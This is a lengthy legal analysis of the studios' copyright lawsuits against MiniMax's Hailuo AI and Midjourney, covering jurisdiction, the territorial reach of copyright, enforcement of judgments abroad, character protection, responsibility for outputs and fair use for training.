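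If a free app with so little American use was enough, a service that charges Americans up to $199.99 a month should be an easier case. But Nanonoble runs most of the business in the right-hand column, which complicates the comparison. VNG was a single company and could not attribute its US dealings to anyone else. The trademark application was so useful to the studios because SXJT filed it itself.

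SXJT could also argue that its users create the disputed pictures. The Ninth Circuit refused jurisdiction over a foreign video site in *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat* (2020), and in *Lang Van* it distinguished *Wanat* because that site's users had uploaded the videos. A generator falls between the two cases because the user types the request but the service makes the picture. The studios' allegations about advertising help them here because MiniMax itself would have chosen the pictures in its advertisements. Some of the advertisements ran on Instagram, which China blocks, so they were presumably meant for customers elsewhere.

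The Ninth Circuit has since ruled in line with *Lang Van*. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Will Co., Ltd. v. Ka Lee* (2022) describes a Japanese producer's suit against a Hong Kong video site. The trial judge had dismissed the suit because he thought the site was not aimed at the US market. The appeals court reversed that decision too, partly because the operators had paid for American hosting that made the site load faster for Americans.

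SXJT can contest jurisdiction again after discovery. The studios will then no longer get the benefit of the doubt on disputed facts and will have to prove them more likely than not. The most useful evidence would be contracts and payment records showing who controls Nanonoble and where the subscription money ends up. SXJT normally can't appeal the May ruling until there is a final judgment.

By then the law may have moved in the studios' favour. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* that the Fifth Amendment, which governs federal courts, does not limit jurisdiction in the same way as the Fourteenth, which governs state courts. *Fuld* concerned a terrorism statute, and lower courts are still working out how the ruling affects Rule 4(k)(2). If they read it broadly, the studios might need fewer American contacts than *Lang Van* requires.

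### Whether US copyright law covers training in China

Even when a court has jurisdiction over a company, the US Copyright Act generally applies only to infringement in the United States. In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), which Nanonoble cited, the Ninth Circuit held that copying done entirely abroad does not infringe a US copyright, even when someone in the United States authorised it. If MiniMax downloaded and stored the films in China and trained its models there, *Subafilms* is a serious obstacle to the studios' training claim.

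The studios have three possible ways around it. One is to look for a copy that MiniMax made in the United States, for instance on a rented American server. That copy would itself infringe unless fair use excused it, and under the Ninth Circuit's *Los Angeles News Service v. Reuters* decisions, it could also let the studios claim profits that MiniMax made abroad by exploiting it. A download from an American website to a computer in Shanghai is a harder case, because MiniMax would argue that the only new copy was made in Shanghai.

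The studios could also argue that the finished model contains copies of their works, as Disney and Universal say of Midjourney's. If MiniMax runs the model on American servers to serve American subscribers, those copies would be in the United States wherever the training took place. This argument depends on a contested theory about what a model is, and on where the servers are, which discovery could establish.

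The last way is to rely on the outputs. When a subscriber in Ohio downloads a video of Shrek, the copy arrives in Ohio. In *Spanski Enterprises v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington held a Polish broadcaster liable for streaming programmes from Poland, because viewers saw them in the United States. That reasoning fits Hailuo AI's outputs well, but it does not support the training claim.

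Blumenfeld let the training claim proceed along with the rest. Loeb & Loeb's summary mentions no finding about where the training happened, and Blumenfeld did not need one to deny the motion, provided the complaint allowed for the possibility that copying took place in the United States. MiniMax could therefore raise the issue again once the studios have evidence. Getty Images had this problem in London in 2025, when it dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed by training an image generator because it could not show that the training took place in the UK.

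Midjourney is less able to use this defence because it is an American company. One Los Angeles judge could therefore rule on whether training is fair use in the studios' case against Midjourney, while another dismisses the same studios' training claim against MiniMax because the copying happened in Shanghai. Losing that claim might cost the studios little in statutory damages, which they can collect only once for each work. But it would weaken their objection to the model itself and give other AI companies a reason to train abroad.

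### Whether China or Singapore would enforce a US judgment

If the studios win in Los Angeles, they would still have to ask a Chinese court to recognise the judgment before they could seize any assets MiniMax has in China. No treaty between the United States and China requires the court to do so.

Chinese courts can still enforce a foreign judgment if the foreign country's courts would do the same for a Chinese one, a principle called reciprocity. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment on this basis. It cited a case in which the federal court in Los Angeles, which is also hearing the studios' suits, had enforced a Chinese judgment against the Robinson Helicopter Company.

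A copyright judgment is harder to enforce in China. At the end of 2021 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that made reciprocity easier to establish, but it excluded intellectual property cases because such rights are territorial. The guidance also lets judges refuse the part of an award that greatly exceeds the plaintiff's actual loss, and the $150,000 maximum for each wilfully infringed work would invite that objection. A Chinese court can also refuse to enforce a judgment if the defendant did not receive a proper summons, so the studios had a reason to prefer the slow official route for service, even apart from the US rules.

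Singapore is more promising, at least for collecting money. Its courts treat a final foreign judgment for a fixed sum as a debt if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to the jurisdiction of its courts. Selling to people there over the internet is not enough. Nanonoble has argued the merits in Los Angeles and brought claims of its own there, so it would struggle to deny that it submitted. It could still argue that a large award of statutory damages is a penalty, which Singapore's courts would not enforce. An award based on the studios' losses or Nanonoble's profits would be less open to that objection.

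An injunction is harder to enforce abroad than an award of money, because this route in Singapore covers only fixed sums. To have a court change what Hailuo AI does inside China, the studios would probably have to sue there under Chinese copyright law. They would have some precedent, because in February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for offering a generator that produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court awarded only 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

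The studios may be satisfied with a US injunction that bars Hailuo AI from the American market, even if they never collect any money from MiniMax in Shanghai.

### The claims that survived

Nanonoble's motion raised a different question, whether the complaint was good enough to go forward. The Supreme Court set the standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The judge disregards bare legal conclusions, such as "MiniMax infringed our copyrights", accepts the remaining factual allegations as true, and decides whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. This standard, called plausibility, requires more than a possibility of liability but less than a probability, so a plausible claim can easily lose at trial.

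The standard especially helps the studios on training, because at this stage they need only ask the judge to infer from the outputs what MiniMax trained on. MiniMax may later explain the outputs differently, for example by saying that it trained its models on fan art and publicity stills of the characters. That would not necessarily excuse MiniMax, because those pictures may also copy the characters, but it would change which works MiniMax had copied.

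Blumenfeld found that the studios "plausibly allege ... widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". He wrote that the defendants' many arguments "miss the forest", according to Bloomberg Law. His order reproduced one of the disputed outputs, a picture of R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*.

On ownership, he held that the complaint identified dozens of characters distinctive enough for copyright to protect them separately from the films. On direct infringement, he accepted the studios' samples as plausible evidence that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted", even though the studios' lawyers, not ordinary subscribers, had generated them. On contributory infringement, he relied on the advertisements featuring the studios' characters.

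Blumenfeld is unlikely to change his mind about whether a film registration can cover a character, which is largely a legal question. His view of the sample outputs is more provisional, because a jury will have to compare the pictures and hear how the lawyers obtained them. The defendants can still raise fair use against the training claim, since it was not among the grounds for dismissal that Loeb & Loeb list. One trial judge's ruling does not bind another, so Judge Kronstadt, who has the Midjourney case, does not have to follow the order. The studios can still cite it to him as persuasive, especially on the characters, where Midjourney makes a similar objection.

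### The case since May

A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss normally has 14 days to answer the complaint, so Nanonoble had until 5 June. MLex reported its answer and counterclaims that day. The studios responded to the counterclaims later in June, the latest step publicly reported. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) said on 22 June that the parties were heading toward discovery. No trial date or settlement talks have been made public.

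Discovery may be slower than in the Midjourney case. Under China's Data Security Law, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court. American judges often order foreign companies to produce evidence despite such laws, after weighing the importance of the evidence against the foreign state's interest. If SXJT still refused, Blumenfeld could penalise it, for example by telling the jury to assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. The studios might then win their claim over training without seeing the training set.

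Nanonoble bases its counterclaims on Hailuo AI's terms of use, which forbid users to enter prompts or create outputs that infringe anyone's rights. The terms also require each user to "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless" Nanonoble against claims related to their use of the service. If that clause binds the studios, they might have to cover Nanonoble's legal costs as well as any damages, so they could lose money even if they win the lawsuit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World knew of no earlier counterclaim like this in a copyright suit against an AI company, and took the number of defences the studios raised as a sign that the counterclaims were a real threat to them.

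The indemnity is unlikely to reach that far. MiniMax trained its models before the studios' investigators used them to make samples, so liability for training hardly arises from anything the investigators did. The same goes for pictures that MiniMax used in its own advertisements or that other subscribers generated. The counterclaim is strongest against damages that rest only on the investigators' samples. Even there, if California law governs the terms, the studios can cite a state statute that voids contracts exempting a party from responsibility for its own wilful injury or violation of law.

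Throughout their response, the studios deny that the terms are enforceable. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, they could have made the less drastic argument that copying a work to use it as evidence in court is fair use, which the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Jartech v. Clancy* (1982). But calling the samples fair use while also presenting them as proof of infringement would have been awkward. Part of the studios' response may point to another answer, that MiniMax had already infringed before any investigator generated a picture.

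Attacking the terms is risky for the studios because they rely on similar terms for their own streaming services and websites. A narrow ruling would suit them best, such as one that a company can't use an indemnity clause to make a copyright owner pay for the company's own infringement. They would be less likely to welcome a ruling that people who click "accept" on a website haven't agreed to its terms.

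## Whether an AI picture of a character is an infringing copy, and who made it

A Midjourney picture of Darth Vader infringes only if copyright protects Vader apart from the *Star Wars* films and the picture resembles him closely enough. Midjourney is the direct infringer only if it also made the picture, rather than its subscriber. The studios have a strong case on their famous characters. Their case is weaker on who made the picture, because the Ninth Circuit has sided with a company whose customers used its equipment to copy television programmes.

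### When copyright protects a character

The test comes from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a Ninth Circuit case about a man who built replicas of the Batmobile and sold them for about $90,000 each. The judges ruled for DC Comics, now one of the plaintiffs against Midjourney and MiniMax. They held that even a car can be a protected character if it meets three conditions:

1. It has physical as well as conceptual qualities, meaning a look and also something like a personality, a role or a set of powers.
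2. Its traits are consistent enough for people to recognise it as the same character wherever it appears. Its exact appearance can change.
3. It is especially distinctive and has some unique elements of expression. A stock figure, such as a magician in the usual magician's costume, fails.

In DC Comics v. Towle, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright protected the Batmobile as a character even though it looked different in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, because in both it was a bat-like crime-fighting car full of gadgets.

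Darth Vader easily passes the *Towle* test. He is a villain with dark powers and a black mask, helmet and robes, and he has kept those traits since 1977. Many villains wear black, but his mask and helmet are distinctive. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery seem to have written their complaint against MiniMax with *Towle* in mind, since they say the characters in one franchise after another have "expressive conceptual and physical qualities". Vader's protection doesn't extend to every dark knight in space, however. In 1977 a New York judge refused to stop the Ideal Toy company from selling a black-clad figure called the Knight of Darkness, finding it too different from Vader.

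An output showing an armoured hero is a harder case, because it may show Iron Man or only a man in flying armour. A man who flies around in a metal suit is a stock figure that nobody owns. Iron Man is more specific: he has red and gold armour, a white glow over the heart and a matching mask, and inside is the eccentric billionaire engineer Tony Stark. He passes the test for protection even though his armour changes from film to film. PetaPixel reproduced a comparison of this kind from the MiniMax complaint, with Hailuo AI's armoured hero flying over a city beside similar scenes from the films. If the output has the red and gold plates and the glowing chest, the studios should win the comparison. If it has a plain silver suit with no light, it probably shares only the idea of a man in flying armour, which the studios don't own.

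Marvel has also relied on that line as a defendant. The publisher of the comic *Radix* accused it of copying armoured suits for the Iron Man films. A New York judge dismissed most of the claim in 2017, leaving only a dispute over a film poster, which Marvel later won. Disney has also benefited from a strict reading of *Towle*. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over Disney's film *Inside Out* by the creator of the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each stood for an emotion. The court found that the characters were too lightly sketched, and had changed too much between versions, to qualify for protection.

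### The objection that the studios registered films, not characters

An American copyright owner normally has to register a work before suing over it, and Nanonoble objected that the studios had registered films, not characters. Judge Blumenfeld answered by citing *Towle*. In a passage that Loeb & Loeb quote, he wrote that protection extends to "'sufficiently distinctive' elements, like comic book characters, contained within the work". On that view, registering a film covers the characters it introduced.

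Nanonoble was also asking for character registrations, which the studios could hardly have obtained. The US Copyright Office registers works that depict a character, such as a drawing or a film, but not the character itself.

Midjourney's version of the objection is more troublesome. It argues that many registrations expressly exclude material relating to the characters. Registrations for sequels and adaptations usually leave out whatever came from earlier works. Iron Man first appeared in a comic in 1963, so the registration for the 2008 film may cover only what the film added to him. To sue over the rest of the character, Marvel would need the registration for the comic. This is mostly a paperwork problem, but it could remove some works from the studios' lists and so reduce the damages.

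If an output closely reproduces a particular shot, the studios can sue over the film itself, without having to prove that copyright protects the character separately. This is why prompts containing "screencap" or "screenshot" are useful to them.

### Substantial similarity, and why style is not enough

The studios must prove that the output came from copying rather than independent creation, and that it took enough of what copyright protects, which courts call substantial similarity. Copying should be easier to prove. If Midjourney trained its model on thousands of pictures of Elsa, the company can't plausibly claim that the model's pictures resemble her by coincidence.

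For the second part, the Ninth Circuit applies two tests. The extrinsic test compares specific features, such as costume, face and pose, after setting aside anything copyright doesn't protect. A judge can decide it before trial. Under the intrinsic test, the jury decides whether an ordinary person would find the works similar in overall concept and feel. Both sides can argue about every picture, since outputs vary. As Bloomberg Law noted, the studios may have to litigate each alleged infringement separately.

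Style alone can't make a picture infringe, because a style is a way of drawing any subject, and copyright does not protect ideas or methods. If a subscriber asks for an invented robot with the rounded, glossy look of a Pixar film, the picture imitates Pixar but probably doesn't infringe. The studios blur the difference between style and character when they say that the Simpsons are visually distinct because of the show's animation style. Their argument is stronger when it rests on Bart's spiked hair, orange-red shirt and blue shorts. A portrait of the subscriber's own family with yellow skin and bulging eyes would borrow only the show's style, but adding a boy with Bart's hair and clothes would copy the character.

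A shared style can still help prove infringement when the picture also copies other elements. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a New York judge held that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of a Manhattan resident's view of the world. The poster copied the cover's layout and the details of several buildings as well as its style.

In a newer case, Alcon Entertainment refused to let Tesla use imagery from *Blade Runner 2049* at a promotional event, and alleges that Tesla and Elon Musk then used an AI generator to make a substitute. They replied that the picture was not substantially similar to the film. The judge refused to dismiss the suit and found the claim of literal copying "sufficiently plausible", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Alcon also sued Warner Bros. Discovery, one of the studios suing AI companies, for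 contributory infringement.

### Three kinds of prompt

To decide whether a picture infringes, courts compare it with the character, whatever the user typed. The prompt's wording matters more to the dispute over who made the picture, but each kind of prompt also raises a different problem in judging similarity.

Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, gives the example "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which names the character. The name leaves little doubt about what the picture is meant to show, but the picture still has to resemble him. In *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, an early informal test of six generators by Tom's Hardware, the reviewer thought Midjourney and two others drew Bugs Bunny particularly badly. A poor enough likeness might not infringe, but by the time Warner Bros. Discovery sued, it could show good likenesses of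 Bugs Bunny.

Marcus and Southen's prompt "Yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" describes a character without naming one. Anyone may use that idea, and someone who typed those words might have wanted an original character. Midjourney returned Minions, so the protected details came from its model, not the prompt. A picture can still infringe when the character's name is left out. In *MGM v. American Honda* (1995), a Los Angeles federal judge blocked a car advertisement whose suave hero was never called James Bond but behaved much like him.

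The prompt "screencap" produced a picture of Elsa, though it neither names nor describes anyone. The picture is as similar to the character as one made on request. Someone who publishes it may infringe copyright without knowing it. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review* warns users that generators can output copyrighted material that a prompt did not specifically call for.

### The argument that the company makes the copy

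Disney and Universal compare Midjourney to a "virtual vending machine", a phrase quoted by Miller (2025), in *Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney*. The comparison suggests that the customer presses a button but the company supplies what comes out. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A new copy comes into existence when Midjourney delivers a picture of Yoda.
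2. The direct infringer is whoever caused that copy. Lawyers call this the volitional conduct rule, although it concerns cause and not intent. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a company must be the proximate cause of the copying, and that running an automatic system is not enough.
3. Midjourney did more than run a system. It gathered the training pictures, trained the model on them and operates the service that makes each new picture.
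4. The subscriber contributes almost nothing that copyright protects. "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" doesn't mention green skin, long ears or a robe. Midjourney's model supplies them.
5. Midjourney is therefore a proximate cause of the copy, even though it would not have made that picture without a request.

The fourth step is the studios' best point. According to Loeb & Loeb, they say that Hailuo AI's outputs often contain background elements, costumes and accessories "beyond what was specified in the prompt". They also told Blumenfeld that the Hailuo AI service itself generates the images. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer, contrasted Midjourney with a hosting site in an interview with Bloomberg Law: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work."

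The fifth point may not follow from the fourth, because someone who photocopies a novel makes the copy without contributing any of its sentences.

### The reply that the user makes it

Midjourney says its tool creates works from scratch to suit users' prompts, and that it can't actively police tens of millions of users. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* predicts that Midjourney will argue its service is a passive tool performing automated tasks that users start.

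The precedents that most help Midjourney concern video recorders, and one of the current plaintiffs lost the first of them. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that when a cable company let customers record programmes on machines in the company's building, the customer who pressed the button made the copy. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Fox v. Dish* (2014), about a recorder that could save the whole prime-time schedule of four networks each night. Dish had designed the feature and set the recording times, but the court held that the customer made the copies because the customer had to switch the feature on.

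The studios can answer that a recorder doesn't supply the programmes. Dish's customers copied existing broadcasts that Dish had permission to carry, while Midjourney had no licence and put the studios' characters into its model itself. In his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished a copy shop, which lets customers decide what to copy, from a video-on-demand service, which chooses what to offer.

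Midjourney supplied its model's training images, as a video service supplies its catalogue, but it scraped them from the internet and may never have picked out Yoda. That could matter under *VHT v. Zillow* (2019). The Ninth Circuit held that the property website Zillow did not directly infringe by automatically displaying photographs that others had supplied, but that it did infringe with photographs its staff had selected and tagged for a searchable collection. The studios' case would therefore be stronger with evidence that Midjourney's employees deliberately sought out film stills or tuned the model to draw famous characters well. Evidence of indiscriminate scraping would help Midjourney on this point, although scraping still involves copying the images.

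Midjourney also has trouble reconciling its comparison to a video recorder with its description of software that creates images from scratch. The more creative work it attributes to the software, the less a subscriber resembles someone pressing "record". The studios could cite the US Copyright Office's January 2025 position that, with current generators, a prompt alone doesn't give users enough control to count as the output's authors. But that wouldn't settle who made the copy, since a person can make an infringing copy without being its author, as someone who photocopies a novel does.

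Whether a court holds the subscriber or Midjourney responsible for a picture could depend on the prompt. A subscriber who types "Yoda" has chosen the character, much as a customer chooses a programme, so the court could hold the subscriber responsible. If the prompt is "screencap" and the picture shows Elsa, the court could hold Midjourney responsible, because the subscriber did not choose her and the company is the only other candidate. Most of the prompts in the studios' complaints name the character, so for those pictures the studios would have to turn to secondary infringement. Their claims over training, advertisements and the public gallery would not depend on who typed the prompt.

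In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics after simple requests. The ruling doesn't bind American judges, but the argument was much the same as in the studios' lawsuits.

Randall McCarthy, another lawyer Bloomberg Law interviewed, defended users differently, arguing that an output may be only a draft that the user goes on to change, and that nobody is "guilty of infringement before you're done painting". But in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that copying at an intermediate stage can infringe even if the final product doesn't, although it found the copying in that case to be fair use. McCarthy's point may therefore support a fair use defence more than it supports the claim that no one has made a copy yet.

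Blumenfeld evidently thought it plausible that the company makes Hailuo AI's outputs, since he let the direct infringement claim over them proceed.

### Samples made by the studios' own lawyers

Nanonoble objected to the lawyers' 52 videos, arguing that an owner can't infringe its own copyright. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026) quotes the authority Nanonoble cited, the Ninth Circuit's *Richmond v. Weiner* (1965). Midjourney's answer to Warner Bros. Discovery includes a related point among its seven defences, that the plaintiffs themselves contributed to one or more of the images.

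*Richmond* doesn't apply well here, because the Ninth Circuit later cited it for the rule that one co-owner of a copyright can't sue another, and Nanonoble owns no share of the copyright in Darth Vader. The objection also works only if the lawyers made the videos, which is in dispute. If Hailuo AI made them, the studios paid someone else to infringe their copyrights rather than doing it themselves.

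The remaining question is whether the studios consented to the copying by requesting the images. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a photographic studio sent an investigator to a photo lab with portraits marked as copyrighted, and the lab copied them. The federal appeals court in St Louis held that the lab had infringed, and that the studio had not given permission by sending an investigator to test it. The decision doesn't bind the Los Angeles judges, but the facts are similar.

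Even if the samples can't count as infringements, they can serve as evidence, because they show what the generator can do and suggest what it was trained on. Blumenfeld used them this way in his May ruling.

The studios also have outputs that their lawyers did not make. Aaron Moss, a copyright lawyer quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, pointed to subscribers' Instagram videos of Spider-Man, the Simpsons, Batman, the Joker and Superman that the studios cited against MiniMax, along with posts on Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. There should be far more in the Midjourney case, which the magistrate judge described in June 2026 as involving "tens of millions of subscriber prompts" associated with the studios' works. The studios need to prove only one infringement of each listed work to collect statutory damages, so they could probably drop their lawyers' samples by trial without weakening their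 case much.

The samples matter more in judging how easily the generator infringes. The judge in the English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* doubted how much a claimant's own test pictures could prove about pictures that ordinary users made "in the wild". A company can fairly object if investigators needed hundreds of attempts or strange wording to get a result, but "Homer Simpson, animated" is a simple prompt. Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, told Bloomberg Law that *The New York Times* had to "coax" its articles out of ChatGPT, while copying by the companies the studios are suing "appears to be a feature rather than a bug".

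Midjourney can't easily check how many of the studios' attempts failed, because the same magistrate judge let the studios withhold the prompts they tried but left out of their complaints. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, a comment on that ruling, argues that it makes it harder to investigate how difficult it is to produce an infringing output. The comment suggests that if a company first shows that it tried to prevent such outputs, the studios would have to show that its safeguards did not work. They could do so with subscribers' prompts and keep their lawyers' failed attempts private.

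### How often generators produce protected characters

Researchers rarely find near-exact copies of training pictures in the output of AI image generators, but they often find recognisable characters. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million pictures with an early version of Stable Diffusion, using captions from the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in its training data. They found only about a hundred near-exact copies. This result would strongly favour the AI companies if copyright protected only exact frames, but its protection is broader.

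Luxi He and colleagues looked for characters instead in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024). They prompted image and video models with descriptions and keywords that left out the characters' names, then checked whether the characters appeared anyway. For example, the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They also found that having software rewrite the prompt, as OpenAI's DALL-E did, was not enough on its own to keep characters out, but worked better when the model also received a list of things to leave out. The models in both studies are now old, so the results are more useful for understanding the problem than for judging today's services.

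In October 2026 Deadline reported on a more recent test of current models, the first quarterly review by VN.ai. The startup sells checks for copyright violations in generative AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. Of the 15 popular generators it tested, Midjourney v8.1 reproduced the studios' characters most often, according to the Russian-language account in Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. All 15, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, produced a protected character at least once without a name in the prompt.

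In its test, VN.ai also counted how often a generator placed characters in scenes that could damage a brand, such as scenes with violence or drugs. Midjourney did so for 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax's H3 model did so in 55% of cases when it made a video from an existing picture. These percentages are not copying rates, because a harmless portrait of Elsa could infringe without counting towards either. The two figures also cover different kinds of request. If a user uploads a picture of Elsa to animate, the user has supplied her protected features, which weakens the studios' argument that the company makes the copy.

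The result for all 15 models supports the studios' claim that generators supply characters nobody asked for by name, but it weakens their point that competing services already filter characters. If every leading generator fails at least sometimes, Midjourney and MiniMax can reply that no one has yet built a filter that always works. However, the result shows only that each model failed at least once, and a service that fails once in a thousand attempts is still a better example for a court order to follow than one that fails every time.

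## Whether training on the studios' works is fair use

Midjourney's main defence to the training claim is that fair use allows it to copy pictures without consent to teach a model what things look like. No US court appears to have ruled on that defence for an image or video generator. Two San Francisco judges accepted a fair use defence for language models in June 2025, and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected one for a legal search tool in September 2026. The studios have a stronger case than the authors who lost in San Francisco, because Midjourney's subscribers receive pictures of the studios' characters, while those authors could not show that the chatbots gave users their books.

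Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair use factors rather than count them. In the legal search case, the trial judge found that two factors favored each side but ruled for the copyright owner because he considered the fourth factor the most important and the first the second most important, according to Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects*. The judge makes the final decision on fair use, though a jury may first have to settle disputed facts, such as whether the owner lost sales.

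### Midjourney's account of training

In its August 2025 answer to Disney and Universal, Midjourney (2025) compares training to the way people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns and techniques rather than memorising individual pictures. It says its models store only statistical relationships between words and visual features, not pictures, and that only a small fraction of its billions of training images may contain frames from the studios' films and series. It calls such training "quintessentially transformative"; in copyright law, a transformative use is one with a new purpose or character.

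The comparison with an artist has two weaknesses. A student who looks at a frame from a film doesn't copy it, whereas Midjourney had to copy pictures onto its own storage before training on them. And a student who learned to draw from *Star Wars* still can't sell pictures of Darth Vader without Disney's permission. The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison in a May 2025 report on AI training, which doesn't bind judges, partly because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they see, while training software works from perfect copies.

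Whether the model stores pictures matters less to fair use than Midjourney suggests in its answer. The studios object to the copies Midjourney made while assembling its training set, and it made those copies whether or not the model stores them. Storage matters more to the studios' other theory, that the finished model is itself a copy. Two European courts disagreed on a similar question in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later, the Munich court that ruled against OpenAI held that OpenAI's models did contain the song lyrics they could reproduce. An American judge who took the Munich view would have to decide whether fair use covers the model as well as the training copies.

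### What counts as a new purpose

The Supreme Court narrowed what counts as a new purpose in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use the photograph as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made that illustration and 15 other works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of the other works on a cover, but paid Goldsmith nothing.

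The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. Seven of the nine justices held that this was not enough. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince, licensed to magazines to illustrate stories about him. If a copy is commercial and has the same or a highly similar purpose, the first factor is likely to favour the owner unless the copier has some other justification. A parodist has such a justification, because mocking a work requires borrowing from it.

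This reasoning weakens the fair use argument for Midjourney's outputs. A subscriber who asks for Yoda usually wants a picture of Yoda to look at, which Disney's own pictures already provide. A new pose or background adds something, as Warhol's colours did, but the purpose stays much the same. Midjourney's use is also plainly commercial, since it admits that its revenue passed $200 million in 2023.

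Midjourney replies that people have legitimate reasons to make pictures of famous characters, including non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas, and social commentary. Some outputs are probably fair use, such as a cartoon that mocks a politician by dressing him as Darth Vader. But Midjourney may not be able to rely on its customers' purposes. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati rejected a copy shop's fair use defence for the course readers it sold, even though students bought them to study.

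Midjourney has a better argument about the training copies, because nobody looks at them for entertainment. Two Ninth Circuit decisions about pictures support it, and both bind the Los Angeles court. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), search engines had copied whole photographs to show small versions in their results. The judges found fair use because the small versions helped people find pictures, a different purpose from that of the original photographs. Authors Alliance (2025), a group of authors that favours wide access to knowledge, argues in a court brief that copying to extract facts and ideas is highly transformative even if the product never reproduces the original.

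The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite view in a brief against OpenAI. It says that training has no transformative purpose, that the image search cases are different, and that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions AI companies rely on. The studios could point out that a search result leads people to the original picture, while a generator can give them a substitute for it.

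### Whether training can be judged apart from the outputs

The first factor therefore depends largely on how broadly the judge defines the use. If he considers only the training, the purpose is to teach a model, and the copies stay out of public view. If he also considers the model's intended use, the purpose includes supplying pictures, some of which show Yoda.

Midjourney can cite *Warhol* for the narrower view. The justices told lower courts to examine the particular use in dispute, and they ruled only on the 2016 magazine licence, not on whether Warhol could make the portraits. The studios can also sue over any infringing output directly, so they don't need to challenge the training to get a remedy. Midjourney's subscribers have made more than a billion images, most of which presumably have nothing to do with the studios. A ruling against the training would put the lawful images at risk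 too.

The studios can reply that Midjourney trained its models in order to sell what they produce, so the purpose of the copying includes producing that output. Earlier courts looked at the result when they excused internal copying, and in two such cases the company was not giving its customers the work it had copied. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of books for a search engine, but only after checking that the public saw short snippets and could not assemble a whole book from them.

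*Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of the two San Francisco rulings, helps both the studios and the AI companies. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately, as Midjourney would want. He held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, so the Ninth Circuit won't review his ruling.

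Midjourney quotes Judge Alsup's description of training as "spectacularly" transformative. But the authors suing Anthropic had not claimed that Claude gave any user an infringing copy of their books, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case, and the studios do allege infringing outputs. Midjourney admits that it has adopted no measures specific to the studios' works, though it denies that the law requires any. Bloomberg Law observed that the studios' emphasis on outputs may undercut the reasoning in the rulings on text models, whose output did not resemble their training material.

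A judge could take a position between the two and treat training as fair use only if the company makes a serious effort to keep copies out of the output. The Copyright Office came close to this in its report, which counted safeguards in a developer's favour. The report also gave an example much like the studios' case, in which a developer trains a general image model further on pictures from a popular animated series and uses it to generate the characters. The Office found it hard to see that use as transformative. Midjourney could answer that it trained on pictures of everything and did not single out *The Simpsons*. Its records of how it chose and weighted its training pictures will show whether that is true.

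### The kind of work and the amount copied

The second factor favours the studios, because animated films and superhero series are highly creative. Midjourney can reply only that the works are already published and that this factor rarely decides a case.

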